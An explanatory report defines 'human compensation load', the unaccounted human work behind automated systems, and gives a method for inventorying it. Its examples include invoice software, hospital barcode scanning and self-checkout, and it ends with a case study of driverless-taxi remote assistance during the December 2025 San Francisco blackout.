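# Human compensation load: finding, measuring and judging the hidden work that keeps automated systems running

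## What human compensation load is and why it goes unseen

Human compensation load is the human work that an automated system needs to deliver acceptable output but that its specification, price or performance figures leave out. It is usually measured in hours per unit of output. "Compensation" here means making up for a shortfall, not pay. The phrase is a descriptive label with no literature of its own. The ideas behind it come from research on invisible work, human factors (how people and machines perform together), resilience engineering (how organisations keep going under disturbance) and the economics of automation.

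Suppose a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a week. Three clerks process them by hand: 1,900 simple ones at two minutes each and 100 awkward ones at 36 minutes each, about 123 hours in all. The company then buys software that reads, matches and pays the simple invoices without help, and the vendor correctly reports that the system is 95% automatic. One clerk leaves. The other two still spend 60 of their 80 weekly hours on the awkward invoices, which take as long as before. The work has fallen by about half, but a manager who thought the 95% measured labour saved would have expected only about six hours to remain.

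The gap arises because the figure counts cases rather than the hours clerks spend on them. The autonomy coefficient, which is the share of decisions an AI system completes without required human intervention, also counts cases. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a paper on handing corporate project reviews to software, shows the difference with illustrative numbers. If 20% of cases stay with people, and each took twice the average time before automation, they account for 40% of the original labour. If automation also makes each of them take 50% longer, they consume 60% of the hours that the whole process used to need.

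The awkward invoices are *exceptions*, cases that the automated system cannot complete by its normal route and passes to a person, either openly, by queueing them, or by failing, as when it pays the wrong amount. The clerks also do *reconciliation*, which means comparing the ledger with the bank statement, finding out why the two differ and correcting them. A clerk who notices that a supplier has changed its bank details twice in a month has spotted a *weak signal*, an early and ambiguous sign of trouble that has not triggered an alarm or rule. When the software refuses a foreign supplier's tax number, a clerk enters a dummy number and adds a note. This is a *workaround*, a practice that departs from the prescribed procedure so that the work can get done. The *residual work* is all the human hours left after automation, including exceptions, review, rework and upkeep. The compensation load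 is the part of the residual work that the official figures omit.

### Hours and dependence

How many hours people put in is one matter, and what happens when they stop is another. A *structural dependency* exists when output falls below its required standard once people withdraw their work or can no longer keep up with it, and no substitute is ready. (Resilience researchers speak of decompensation when the failure comes suddenly, after people have masked a growing trouble until their capacity ran out.)

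Suppose that 40 of the clerks' 60 hours go on retyping order numbers from one supplier's scanned invoices, and that the supplier has long offered a tested electronic feed that is ready to switch on. The system currently needs the typing, so the 40 hours belong to the load. But if both clerks fell ill, the company could switch on the feed that afternoon and still pay this supplier on time. Now suppose that one clerk also spends ten minutes every Friday deleting duplicates from the payment file before it goes to the bank, and that nobody else knows how to recognise them. If that clerk were away, the company would pay some suppliers twice. A company that ranked the two tasks by hours would protect the typing, even though it depends more on the Friday deletions.

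### What does not count

*Declared oversight* is human review that is part of the stated design, with assigned staff, time and authority. If company procedure requires a finance manager to approve every payment above a certain sum, and the manager has two hours a week for it and the power to refuse, the work is openly accounted for and adds nothing to the load. The staff, time and authority must exist in practice. If a procedure names an approver but gives that person no time for the job, the evenings the approver spends on it count as load.

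Human compensation load also excludes one-off installation. Canale reports initial implementation separately, as a cost of transition, and includes recurring adaptation in the ongoing account. For example, a consultant's one-time matching of supplier codes to a new system counts as installation, but if a clerk has to match them again after every update, that work counts as compensation.

Labelling data to train a model is the third exclusion and the hardest to apply. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), a five-year study of people who do small online tasks on demand, describes a worker who tagged pictures of "camelback" couches so that search engines could learn to recognise them. That work helped to build the system rather than rescue any particular search. From outside, the two kinds of work can look identical, as they did in a dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, where cameras and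 sensors track what shoppers pick up and charge them as they leave. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2024) recounts a press report that some 1,000 workers in India had manually reviewed roughly 70% of the transactions in 2022. Amazon replied that those workers were doing ordinary labelling and annotation. The test is whether shoppers' bills depended on the reviewers. Time spent on a correction that fixed a bill would count as load even if the correction also went into the training data.

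### The pilot and the shopper

A pilot who watches an autopilot is doing declared oversight, because the airline rosters the pilot, pays for the hours and grants the authority to disconnect the autopilot. This is easy to miss because the work seems at first to be the purest case of a person covering for a machine. Declaring the work records its cost, but the aircraft still relies on it just as much. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), a review of the research on people and automation, cites a count of 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly.

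The effort people make to stay able to take over from an automated system can go unrecorded. Suppose an airline's training budget assumes that routine flying keeps pilots in practice, but the autopilot now does the routine flying. Pilots who keep up their hand-flying in their own time are then doing compensation work that doesn't appear in any figures.

Shoppers who scan their own groceries at a self-checkout are harder to classify. Moradi and colleagues call such machines pseudo-automation, because they automate little of the cashier's task and move it to an unpaid customer. The customers' minutes count as compensation load when a retailer reports fewer staff hours per sale and credits the machine, because its performance figures leave those minutes out. They count even though the shop chose a machine that customers visibly operate, so the work is not missing from the specification. If the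 shop openly gave a discount for scanning, the price would account for the work and the minutes would no longer count.

The employees' side of self-checkout is easier to classify. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers, who described helping several customers at once, clearing up mistakes and watching for theft. The ordinary lanes also became harder to work, because customers with easy baskets went to the machines and left the cashiers with the rest. This is the same effect as in the invoice example, but here the extra effort occurs at tills without machines, so a count confined to the self-checkout area would miss it. Twenty-two interviews are enough to establish that these kinds of work exist, but not to measure how many hours they take.

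### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation produces such work. It mainly covers process plants, such as chemical works, where operators control continuous production from a control room. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable tries to eliminate the operator, but still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Nobody has planned these tasks as a job, and they can be an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them.

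Operators usually still have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades as well, because people most easily recall what they use often, and because they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Those who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to step in quickly has no time to do this. These problems matter most when something has already gone wrong, because the job then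 demands more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log is a poor remedy, since they can copy out readings without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, no person can check those decisions as they happen.

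In 1983, Bainbridge reported some concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a count of today's hours can mislead badly, because the load may look small for years while veterans do the work quickly, then grow when they retire, even if the software doesn't change. This was more a concern than a finding at the time, but Endsley has since collected reports of skill loss from aviation and driving. Endsley calls the general pattern an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over.

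The argument applies more strongly to some systems than to others. Bainbridge allowed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and cited simulator experiments in which people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. The invoice clerks, who handle 100 exceptions a week, will keep their skills. The worker who has to rescue the system only twice a year is at risk of losing them. For that worker, Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice, though she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Hours spent training are also residual work, and she suggested that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

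### Neighbouring terms

Researchers have named several kinds of hidden work, but each term only partly describes human compensation load. *Articulation work*, a term from the sociologist Anselm Strauss, refers to the specifics of fitting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that work flows (*The Articulation of Project Work*, 1988). It applies to mountaineering expeditions as well as software, so it does not single out work caused by a machine's shortcomings. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, add that studies in this tradition focused on coordination among workers and neglected the relation between workers and the owners who profit from their labour.

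In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, Ekbia and Nardi coined *heteromation* for technologies that push critical tasks onto end users. Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, later tied the word to labour that earns little or nothing. The later meaning therefore excludes the salaried invoice clerk but includes people who write online reviews or play computer games, who are not necessarily making up for a machine's failure.

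Gray and Suri coined the term *ghost work* for the human labour, often deliberately hidden, behind apps, websites and AI systems. They had on-demand workers in mind, so the term includes labelling training data but excludes work done by regular employees and customers. The closest term to human compensation load is *patchwork*, which Fox and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the work people do to fill the gap between what an AI system is claimed to do and what it does.

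### Why the work stays out of sight

When compensation succeeds, it leaves no record. If a clerk corrects an invoice before payment, the ledger shows the same entry as if the software had handled it alone. Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, give a first-person case from a university. One of them was building an assistant on Microsoft Copilot so that non-technical staff could ask questions about a staff development fund. The transaction log, on course to pass 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, was too large for the model to process at once. The author wrote a script that joined and summarised the data into files small enough for the model to process, and the assistant worked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that developing the fix in private obscured the labour behind it, and that shadow systems of this sort also conceal the limitation that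 made them necessary.

People who do such work may not think it worth reporting. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* is an essay by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory. It describes repairs that often took several days to two weeks, and engineers who dismissed this work as "just tinkering". Asking workers to list their compensating tasks will miss any they have come to see as trivial.

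Compensation work can also go unseen because its hours are recorded in another department's budget. When purchasing staff phone suppliers about order numbers that the invoice software has rejected, their time is counted under purchasing and the finance department shows a saving. Canale tracks the same work across teams and suppliers because the hours are still worked even if the department or job title changes. Managers may also leave the work out in good faith because they see it as a passing nuisance. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) cites earlier research by Irani on how people describe this labour as temporary, awaiting an engineering fix. The fix often arrives, but Gray and Suri observe that workers then move on to the next task that software cannot yet do, so the overall load can persist even when each task is temporary.

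Many of the workers are not employees of the firm whose system they support. Gray and Suri describe an identity check that Uber introduced in 2016, in which software compares a driver's selfie with the photograph on file. If the driver has shaved off a beard, the software may flag the account and send both photographs to a contract worker, perhaps in Hyderabad, who is timed while comparing them. By their figures, these human reviews decided about one in 100 American pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day, without the driver or passenger knowing. Official statistics revealed little of this work because the main US government survey of contingent work counted only people's primary jobs. Rahman and Sultana's *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), based on eight months of fieldwork in Bangladesh, found that some platform workers also mask their identities to cope with the platforms' terms.

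Finally, sellers gain when their systems appear autonomous. Graham (2024), in *The Hidden Human Cost of AI*, argues that AI companies want buyers to see them as innovators and not as the firms behind "vast digital sweatshops". Mary Gray said in an interview with the journalist Karen Hao that ghost work begins when a seller pitches a product as involving no humans. Graham and Gray both advocate for these workers, and a motive to hide labour does not prove that a given company hides it. Direct observation is rarer, but the researcher in Just Tech's essay watched a speaker at a technology conference ask a humanoid robot for a hug and receive one, while an operator with a virtual-reality headset, just out of the audience's view, controlled its every movement. The presenters did not acknowledge the intensive training needed to operate such robots.

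## Tracing what people do around an automated system

An investigator looking for hidden work will usually receive a process diagram and some job descriptions. These describe the *prescribed work*, the steps people are supposed to take. The *actual work* is what they do to get an acceptable result, and compensating tasks lie in the gap between the two. Designers who misjudge a job can widen that gap. Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, argues that AI systems for school teaching, social work and home health care often rest on a reductive picture of the job and fail in use for that reason. An investigator who relies on the same picture will overlook the tasks the designers missed. A safer method starts from the output and works back, in six steps, to everyone who helped produce it.

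### 1. Fix the output and the boundary

The investigator begins by writing down what the system must deliver, in terms an outsider could check. For the invoice company, "each supplier receives the right amount, once, by the due date" works better than "the software processes invoices" because it makes the clerk who deletes duplicates every Friday part of the process. The investigator then follows each case from when the supplier sends the invoice until nobody has anything left to do about it, including any work by other departments, contractors and customers.

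Whether a task counts at all can depend on the choice of output. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, studied Shucle, a South Korean on-demand transit service in which software pools several passengers in one vehicle and keeps revising the route. They interviewed 16 drivers for 40 to 60 minutes each, about a year and a half after the service started in the drivers' cities. A new booking can cause a detour that is efficient overall but makes someone already on board late. The drivers described four kinds of resulting work: judging which decisions will annoy a passenger, absorbing the annoyance, improvising an explanation without being able to see why the software changed the route, and adjusting the ride, for example by stopping closer to where the passenger wants to go.

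Sohn and colleagues accept that the software would run without any of this. The apologies probably count as compensation if the output is defined as a passenger who will book again, but not if it is defined as a passenger delivered to a stop. One driver feared that passengers who got no apology would delete the app. The wider definition seems right here, because passengers' ratings count towards drivers' evaluations, so the operator already treats the passenger's experience as part of the service. The investigator should settle the definition before the fieldwork, since a definition chosen afterwards can exclude an awkward finding.

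### 2. Follow whole cases to their end

Next the investigator picks some cases and follows each one to its final outcome, noting everyone who handles it. The sample should include cases that the software recorded as clean successes, since a clerk may have corrected some of them. The aim at this stage is to find kinds of task, not to estimate how common they are, so the investigator can stop when new cases no longer reveal new kinds of task. A few weeks of cases will miss work that happens only at year-end or during an outage, so the investigator has to ask about those times separately.

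Hospital barcode systems show how much system logs leave out, even though logs are the obvious place to start when following a case. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. The software checks the patient, drug, dose, route and time against the order and warns of any mismatch. The nurse can override the warning but has to enter a reason.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how five American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the system and analysed a month of logs from four of the hospitals. At the fifth, a team that included pharmacists, nurses and engineers mapped how giving a drug could go wrong, with the causes and effects of each failure (a *failure mode and effects analysis*).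 Using all five methods, the researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, including dead batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed.

In the logs, nurses overrode the drug scan in 31,772 of 307,698 administrations (10.3%) and the patient scan in 6,035 of 142,203 (4.2%). These figures include only overrides for which nurses gave a usable reason, and Koppel and colleagues caution that the figures do not measure how often workarounds happen. For 24,620 of the drug overrides, more than three-quarters, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, not whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault.

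Other workarounds cause no override. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, in supply closets or on their belts, and when they scanned a copy, the computer recorded the patient as if the nurse had been at the bedside. The logs were evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround.

### 3. Watch the work

Direct observation helped identify 13 of the 15 types and was the only method that revealed one of them. In that type, some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms or had to stay plugged into a hallway socket, so nurses took only the scanner into the room and could not see the cart's warning if they had the wrong patient.

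Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) reports a Norwegian study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 medications to 213 patients and saw departures from policy in more than half of observations. This is a good reason not to treat an override rate as an upper limit on departures from policy, although the result is not directly comparable with the 10.3% in the American logs because the hospitals, the years and the things counted all differ.

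An observer also needs to know what to look for. *Patchwork* (Fox, Shorey and colleagues, 2023) used participant observation and interviews at two American waste-labour sites, and found frontline workers continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing AI equipment. It distinguished three kinds of patchwork, which Moradi and colleagues summarise. In *compensating patchwork*, a worker does the machine's job when it fails, for example by mopping up water that a floor-cleaning robot has left behind. *Observation patchwork* means watching a machine for signs of breakdown. *Collaborative patchwork* means fitting the machine and its surroundings to each other, for example by moving a bottle so that a recycling robot can pick it up. This last kind is probably the easiest to overlook, because it happens before anything has gone wrong and can look like ordinary tidying.

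At a recycling plant in the same research project, robots were meant to pick out valuable plastics without help. Moody College of Communication's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them* reports that a sorter had to stand beside them nearly all the time to collect what they dropped or missed. The sorters checked the robots every ten minutes and had built their own tools for freeing trapped rubbish, none of which appeared in a training manual. The researchers spent dozens of hours at the plant, and one of them went every week and could talk to the sorters in Spanish, most sorters' first language. A short tour would have revealed much less, and the sorters said that executives came once a month and admired the machines.

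But observers cannot see what people are thinking. When a detour appeared on the screen, one Shucle driver would start watching the passenger in the mirror for signs of trouble, but an observer in the back seat would notice only someone driving.

### 4. Collect private files, messages and objects

Some compensating work leaves traces in files the company does not know about. The investigator should ask to see people's own spreadsheets, scripts, notes and message threads, and ask what each is for. A private spreadsheet often exists because the official system lacks a field or a check that somebody needs.

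Objects can also serve as records that a search of the computer system would miss. Kang and Fox (2022), in *Stories from the Frontline*, studied an airport that was trying out four floor-cleaning robots. A shift manager there could not tell whether the robot company's technician had been to fix a fault, so he parked the faulty robot in a storage closet and laid a spare scrubber on top. If the scrubber had moved, he assumed someone had dealt with the problem.

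Messages can reveal work that an outsider could not observe. In the university case that Lee and colleagues describe, the author whose script made the Copilot assistant usable reconstructed the work from field notes and old emails. By this account, writing the script took less effort than easing colleagues' fears for their jobs and getting past managers who resisted the project, which at one point stalled for months until a senior academic stepped in. This is one party's version of a dispute, and the managers' motives in particular are the author's interpretation. Much of that effort was also part of a one-off installation, which the compensation load excludes.

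Files show that someone built a workaround, but rarely how long it takes to use or whether anyone still uses it. People who keep the method in their heads leave no file. The investigator should ask people to open their own files rather than search their mailboxes. A search might find more, but it would make everyone guarded in the interviews that follow.

### 5. Interview across departments, contractors and customers

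Interviews reveal why people do what an observer sees them do. In Moradi and colleagues' study of self-checkout, some of the 22 cashiers interviewed said that when they suspected theft, they blamed the machine to avoid accusing the customer. Others pressed so much friendly help on a suspect that the person abandoned the goods. The researchers call the first tactic *scapegoating* and the second *hyperservicing*. An observer could easily mistake scapegoating for complaining about computers and hyperservicing for good service. The researchers class both as *relational patchwork*, the work of mending conflicts between people that gaps in the machine have created.

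The answers depend partly on whom the investigator asks. Moradi and colleagues found their first ten cashiers through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum for retail workers. Since these people might have been unusually hostile to self-checkout, the researchers recruited another 12 through a Facebook advertisement, and noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups. All the cashiers had at least a year's continuous experience with the machines, but only two had left the job, so the sample is weak evidence about people who quit. It also included no customers, although customers do most of the scanning. Interviews are also a poor way to measure time, because some attendants described long dull stretches broken by sudden rushes, and few people could divide such a shift into minutes from memory.

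A good way to find the next interviewee is to ask each person what they did the last time a case went wrong and whom they contacted. That contact may work for another employer or in another country, as the remote staff who assist driverless cars can. The airport case involved three organisations. The airport's administrators had brought in the robots, a contractor employed the cleaners, and the robots' maker sent the technician. The cleaners had assumed that the technician would look after the robots, while the technician thought the biggest challenge was getting people used to the equipment. Two shift managers believed that several collisions and near misses had followed software updates that nobody had told them about. The investigator has to compare these accounts to see that nobody's main job was the daily care of the robots.

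Customers are harder to reach than staff, but they know things that staff do not. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), an essay by one of the patchwork researchers, mentions public employees who take over when a chatbot has confused someone. Those employees can describe the people who got through to them, but not the ones who struggled with the chatbot and gave up.

### Why people leave things out

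Workers may hide a workaround that the rules forbid. The nurses in the barcode study knew they were being watched, and Koppel and colleagues expected them to follow the rules more closely as a result. If so, the list of 15 types is more likely to be too short than too long. Using several kinds of evidence is the best protection, because a copied barcode stays on the doorjamb even if the nurse avoids using it that day. Koppel and colleagues used the override reasons in the logs to decide what to watch and ask about next. Questions about obstacles, such as what a nurse does when a label will not scan, are easier to answer honestly than questions about breaking rules. Koppel and colleagues recommend that hospitals coach staff on the rules instead of punishing them, which also gives staff less reason to hide workarounds.

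Hospital staff often reported persistent workarounds themselves, and committees routinely discussed them, so an investigator can learn a good deal by sitting in on an ordinary meeting. But a workaround can also become so normal that people regard it as best practice and no longer think to mention it. An investigator can find these workarounds by comparing what people do with the written policy.

Managers tend to describe the procedure rather than what workers actually do, often sincerely. At the airport, the lead manager and an administrator described the robots as "augmenting existing work". During 20 months of fieldwork, Kang and Fox shadowed managers and interviewed administrators and engineers, but found that the janitors' experience was still largely missing. They therefore held two half-hour sessions with 16 janitors before the morning shift, in a storage room because the managers'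 offices were within earshot of the break room. They brought comic strips based on their earlier observations, including one in which a worker removes the scrubbers from a stalled robot so it can keep disinfecting with ultraviolet light. The janitors could discuss the picture without confessing to anything. They described robots that stopped abruptly and spilled water, and calls to drop what they were doing and deal with it.

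An investigator can take the same precaution by talking to workers out of their managers' hearing. The investigator can also ask a manager for the written procedure, then watch a case and mark every departure from it. The document itself may also be informative. When a senior shift manager at the airport went through the official checklist for maintaining the robots, he circled five of its 14 tasks because he had received no training in them.

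Workers' accounts need checking as well. The airport had cut its janitors from 79 to about ten early in the pandemic and had not yet brought them all back. Each janitor reported two or three extra tasks, but some of these were due to the staff shortage rather than the robots.

A truthful account can also harm the person who gives it. One Shucle driver admitted speeding to make up for delays. Others let passengers off near a designated stop instead of at it, which may look like disobedience in the log. Sohn and colleagues warn against responding to such findings with more metrics or surveillance. Before the fieldwork starts, the investigator should get management's written agreement not to use the findings to discipline workers or set individual targets. The inventory should name roles, not people, but this doesn't protect someone who is the only person in a role, as with the Friday deletions,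 so it is wise to let workers correct the entries about their own work before any manager reads them. Moradi and colleagues replaced names in their transcripts and deleted the recordings, but two cashiers still asked not to be recorded. Investigators cannot promise to keep quiet about an immediate danger to a patient or passenger, and it is fairer to tell workers this before they say anything.

### 6. Write the inventory

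Each entry describes one task, even if several people do it. An entry may need to list more than one trigger, since Koppel and colleagues linked 19 of their 31 causes to giving a drug without scanning it. Some triggers lie outside the software, as when the pharmacy sends a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order.

The inventory should include workarounds that save effort as well as those that add to it. A nurse who goes looking for a scanner with a charged battery is making up for a fault. Scanning a barcode on a doorjamb, by contrast, saves the nurse time by skipping a check, and may add no hours to the load. But it still shows where the system does not fit the ward, and the investigator can decide later whether it does harm.

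The entry should say whether someone measured the time or guessed it. One airport janitor complained in the break room that the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine, which is a useful lead but not a measurement. It also helps to note whether anyone has seen the consequence happen or people only expect it. The last field, which shows where the work is recorded, helps to decide whether the task belongs to the compensation load.

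In the entry for the Friday deletions, the trigger is a payment file that contains duplicates, and the task is to remove them before the file goes to the bank. One clerk, who has no deputy, does this and estimates that it takes about ten minutes a week. The skill is recognising the duplicates. There are no written instructions for doing so, and no record of the work. If the clerk skipped the task, the company would pay some suppliers twice.

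| Field | What to write | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or fault that starts the task, and how often it occurs | |
| Task | What the person does, step by step | |
| Person | Role, employer and any deputy; customers count too | |
| Time | Minutes each time, and whether measured or estimated | |
| Skill | What the person has to know, and where they learned it | |
| Consequence if omitted | What would go wrong, how soon, and whether anyone has seen it happen | |
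| Where recorded | The log, budget, job description or private file that shows the work, or "nowhere" | |

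## Exception handling: from driverless taxis to services run mostly by people

An inventory lists the tasks people do around a system, but it doesn't show whether they rescue the system now and then or do most of its work. Driverless taxis illustrate the difference well because their makers handle exceptions in a fairly standard way. When the driving software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a person in an operations centre. The industry calls this *remote assistance*. The person advises the software but does not steer or brake; doing so would be *remote driving*.

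Much of what outsiders know about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator. In February 2026 he wrote to seven companies that develop or run driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their replies describe the procedure well, but they are the companies' own accounts, written with good reason to reassure him.

### How a car gets help

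The vehicle's software starts the request for remote help. One of Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, can send a request to a remote specialist when it meets an unusual road closure. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares these specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, told Markey in its own reply that its software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the car could confidently go on alone. Its agents do not watch cars and wait for trouble, the company said.

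Waymo's system then matches the request with an available agent whose training covers that kind of task. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. In others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and, by Waymo's account, usually resolves the problem before the agent answers.

Motional's reply describes a case in which a car near a pick-up point meets unfamiliar traffic controls, stops, and sends the agent a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area. The software then rechecks the surroundings and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds the manoeuvre safe. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

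At Waymo the exchange usually takes seconds. The agent then returns to the pool and may help a different car next. If advice is not enough, someone has to go to the vehicle. Motional sends field staff, and Waymo has a specialist team in the United States that arranges towing and talks to the police.

Tesla gives its agents the most power. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they cannot exceed 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 its staff had used it only in training. The other five companies told Markey that their agents cannot drive the vehicles.

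If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car that cannot keep a stable connection looks for a place to pull over, and a Motional car moves to a safe position or stays in one. Zoox also plans for agents who are reachable but too busy. It says in its reply that it monitors their workload in real time and, if necessary, calls in more agents, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

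These fallbacks are meant to keep a vehicle from crashing. They do not get the passenger to the destination, and a stopped car can be in somebody's way.

### How often people step in

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Waymo then had 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. The company declined to give Markey its ratio of agents to vehicles, calling it confidential, but these figures imply one agent for about every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per agent would be lower, since some of the fleet is always charging or parked.

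The same figures give a rough upper limit on the agents' work. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars drive about ten miles for each ride, which would take a human driver half an hour at 20 miles an hour. The remote agents' time is therefore about 6% of the time a human would spend driving. If Waymo's figures are right, its agents cannot be secretly driving the cars. The calculation leaves out roadside crews, cleaners and mechanics, so it does not measure all the residual work.

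The ceiling doesn't show how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that all seven companies refused to disclose this. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests means little, since the software resolves most of them before an agent replies. May Mobility argued that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead.

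Both objections are partly valid against a raw count. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would have excluded requests the software settled by itself, and no company supplied it either.

Motional came closest. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were for getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. Motional credits improvements in its software and may well be right, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased. Without the total number of interactions, nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents are doing less work.

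### Are the cars safe without help?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles can drive safely without remote assistance and that the software will ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office contrasted these assurances with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

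The incident is good evidence against the assurance about dangerous advice, because a single case is enough to disprove a guarantee. It doesn't show how often the safeguard fails or what the car would have done if nobody had answered. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence or had seen an outdated picture, but did not establish that either issue caused the error.

The companies' examples of rejected advice may help to explain the failure. They involve obstacles, such as a cyclist or an object in the planned path. A check for obstacles would not necessarily stop a car from passing a stopped school bus, because passing may be physically possible even though it is illegal. In such a case, the agent's judgement matters more than the companies suggest when they call it mere advice.

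Markey's office also criticised the delay on the link between vehicles and agents. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its centres in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. These figures measure signal travel time and exclude the wait for a free agent, which was the greater problem in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

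On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the cars could in principle cross without help. But the software sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written after the power came back, that it had introduced these confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages. This time many cars met dark signals during the same few hours, and their requests arrived faster than the agents could answer, so cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

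Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data that city officials cited at a hearing in March. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports the figure as stoppages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, instead refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis. The count of stoppages is the better figure to use, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 different cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some cars stopped in traffic lanes rather than at signals.

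Waymo runs a telephone line for first responders, on which one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. People had to move more than 60 of them. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, and that first responders moved a car in two cases. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63, including at least two that first responders handled.

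The disruption lasted into the next day. Some city supervisors blamed the use of agents in the Philippines, but Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told them that the agents' location had made no difference. The evidence favours Waymo on this point, since an extra tenth of a second of delay cannot explain a two-minute stop. Too many requests came in at once for the agents on duty. Jain also said that Waymo studies demand and can add agents to match it, but it did not do so quickly enough on the night of the blackout.

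### Work for firefighters and dispatchers

The agents' work is largely declared, because Waymo assigns people to it and publishes how many are on duty. The time firefighters and dispatchers spend on Waymo's cars is a clear example of human compensation load, because those figures exclude it, the city pays for it, and the only related expense in Waymo's accounts might be a towing bill.

Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, told the supervisors that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely. But they can't always get through, and sometimes the agent can't move the car, so they have to move it themselves. During the blackout, one firefighter left other duties to deal with a Waymo that had entered an emergency scene. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". SFCTA reports that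 Waymo agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

Waymo had also trained more than 25,000 first responders in how to deal with its vehicles. The training is sensible preparation, but it also takes up their time.

Moving two cars takes very little time, but a firefighter is most likely to have to move a Waymo during an emergency, when firefighters are hardest to spare. A yearly average would hide this, because ten minutes during a fire would count the same as ten minutes on a quiet afternoon.

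### What Waymo changed

Waymo's most important fix was to remove the need for some human help. Jain said at the hearing that the company could now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars would no longer need to contact an agent at a dark signal. This should work better than hiring alone, because a large enough outage could overwhelm a larger staff too. Waymo also reported better staffing for major incidents, more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

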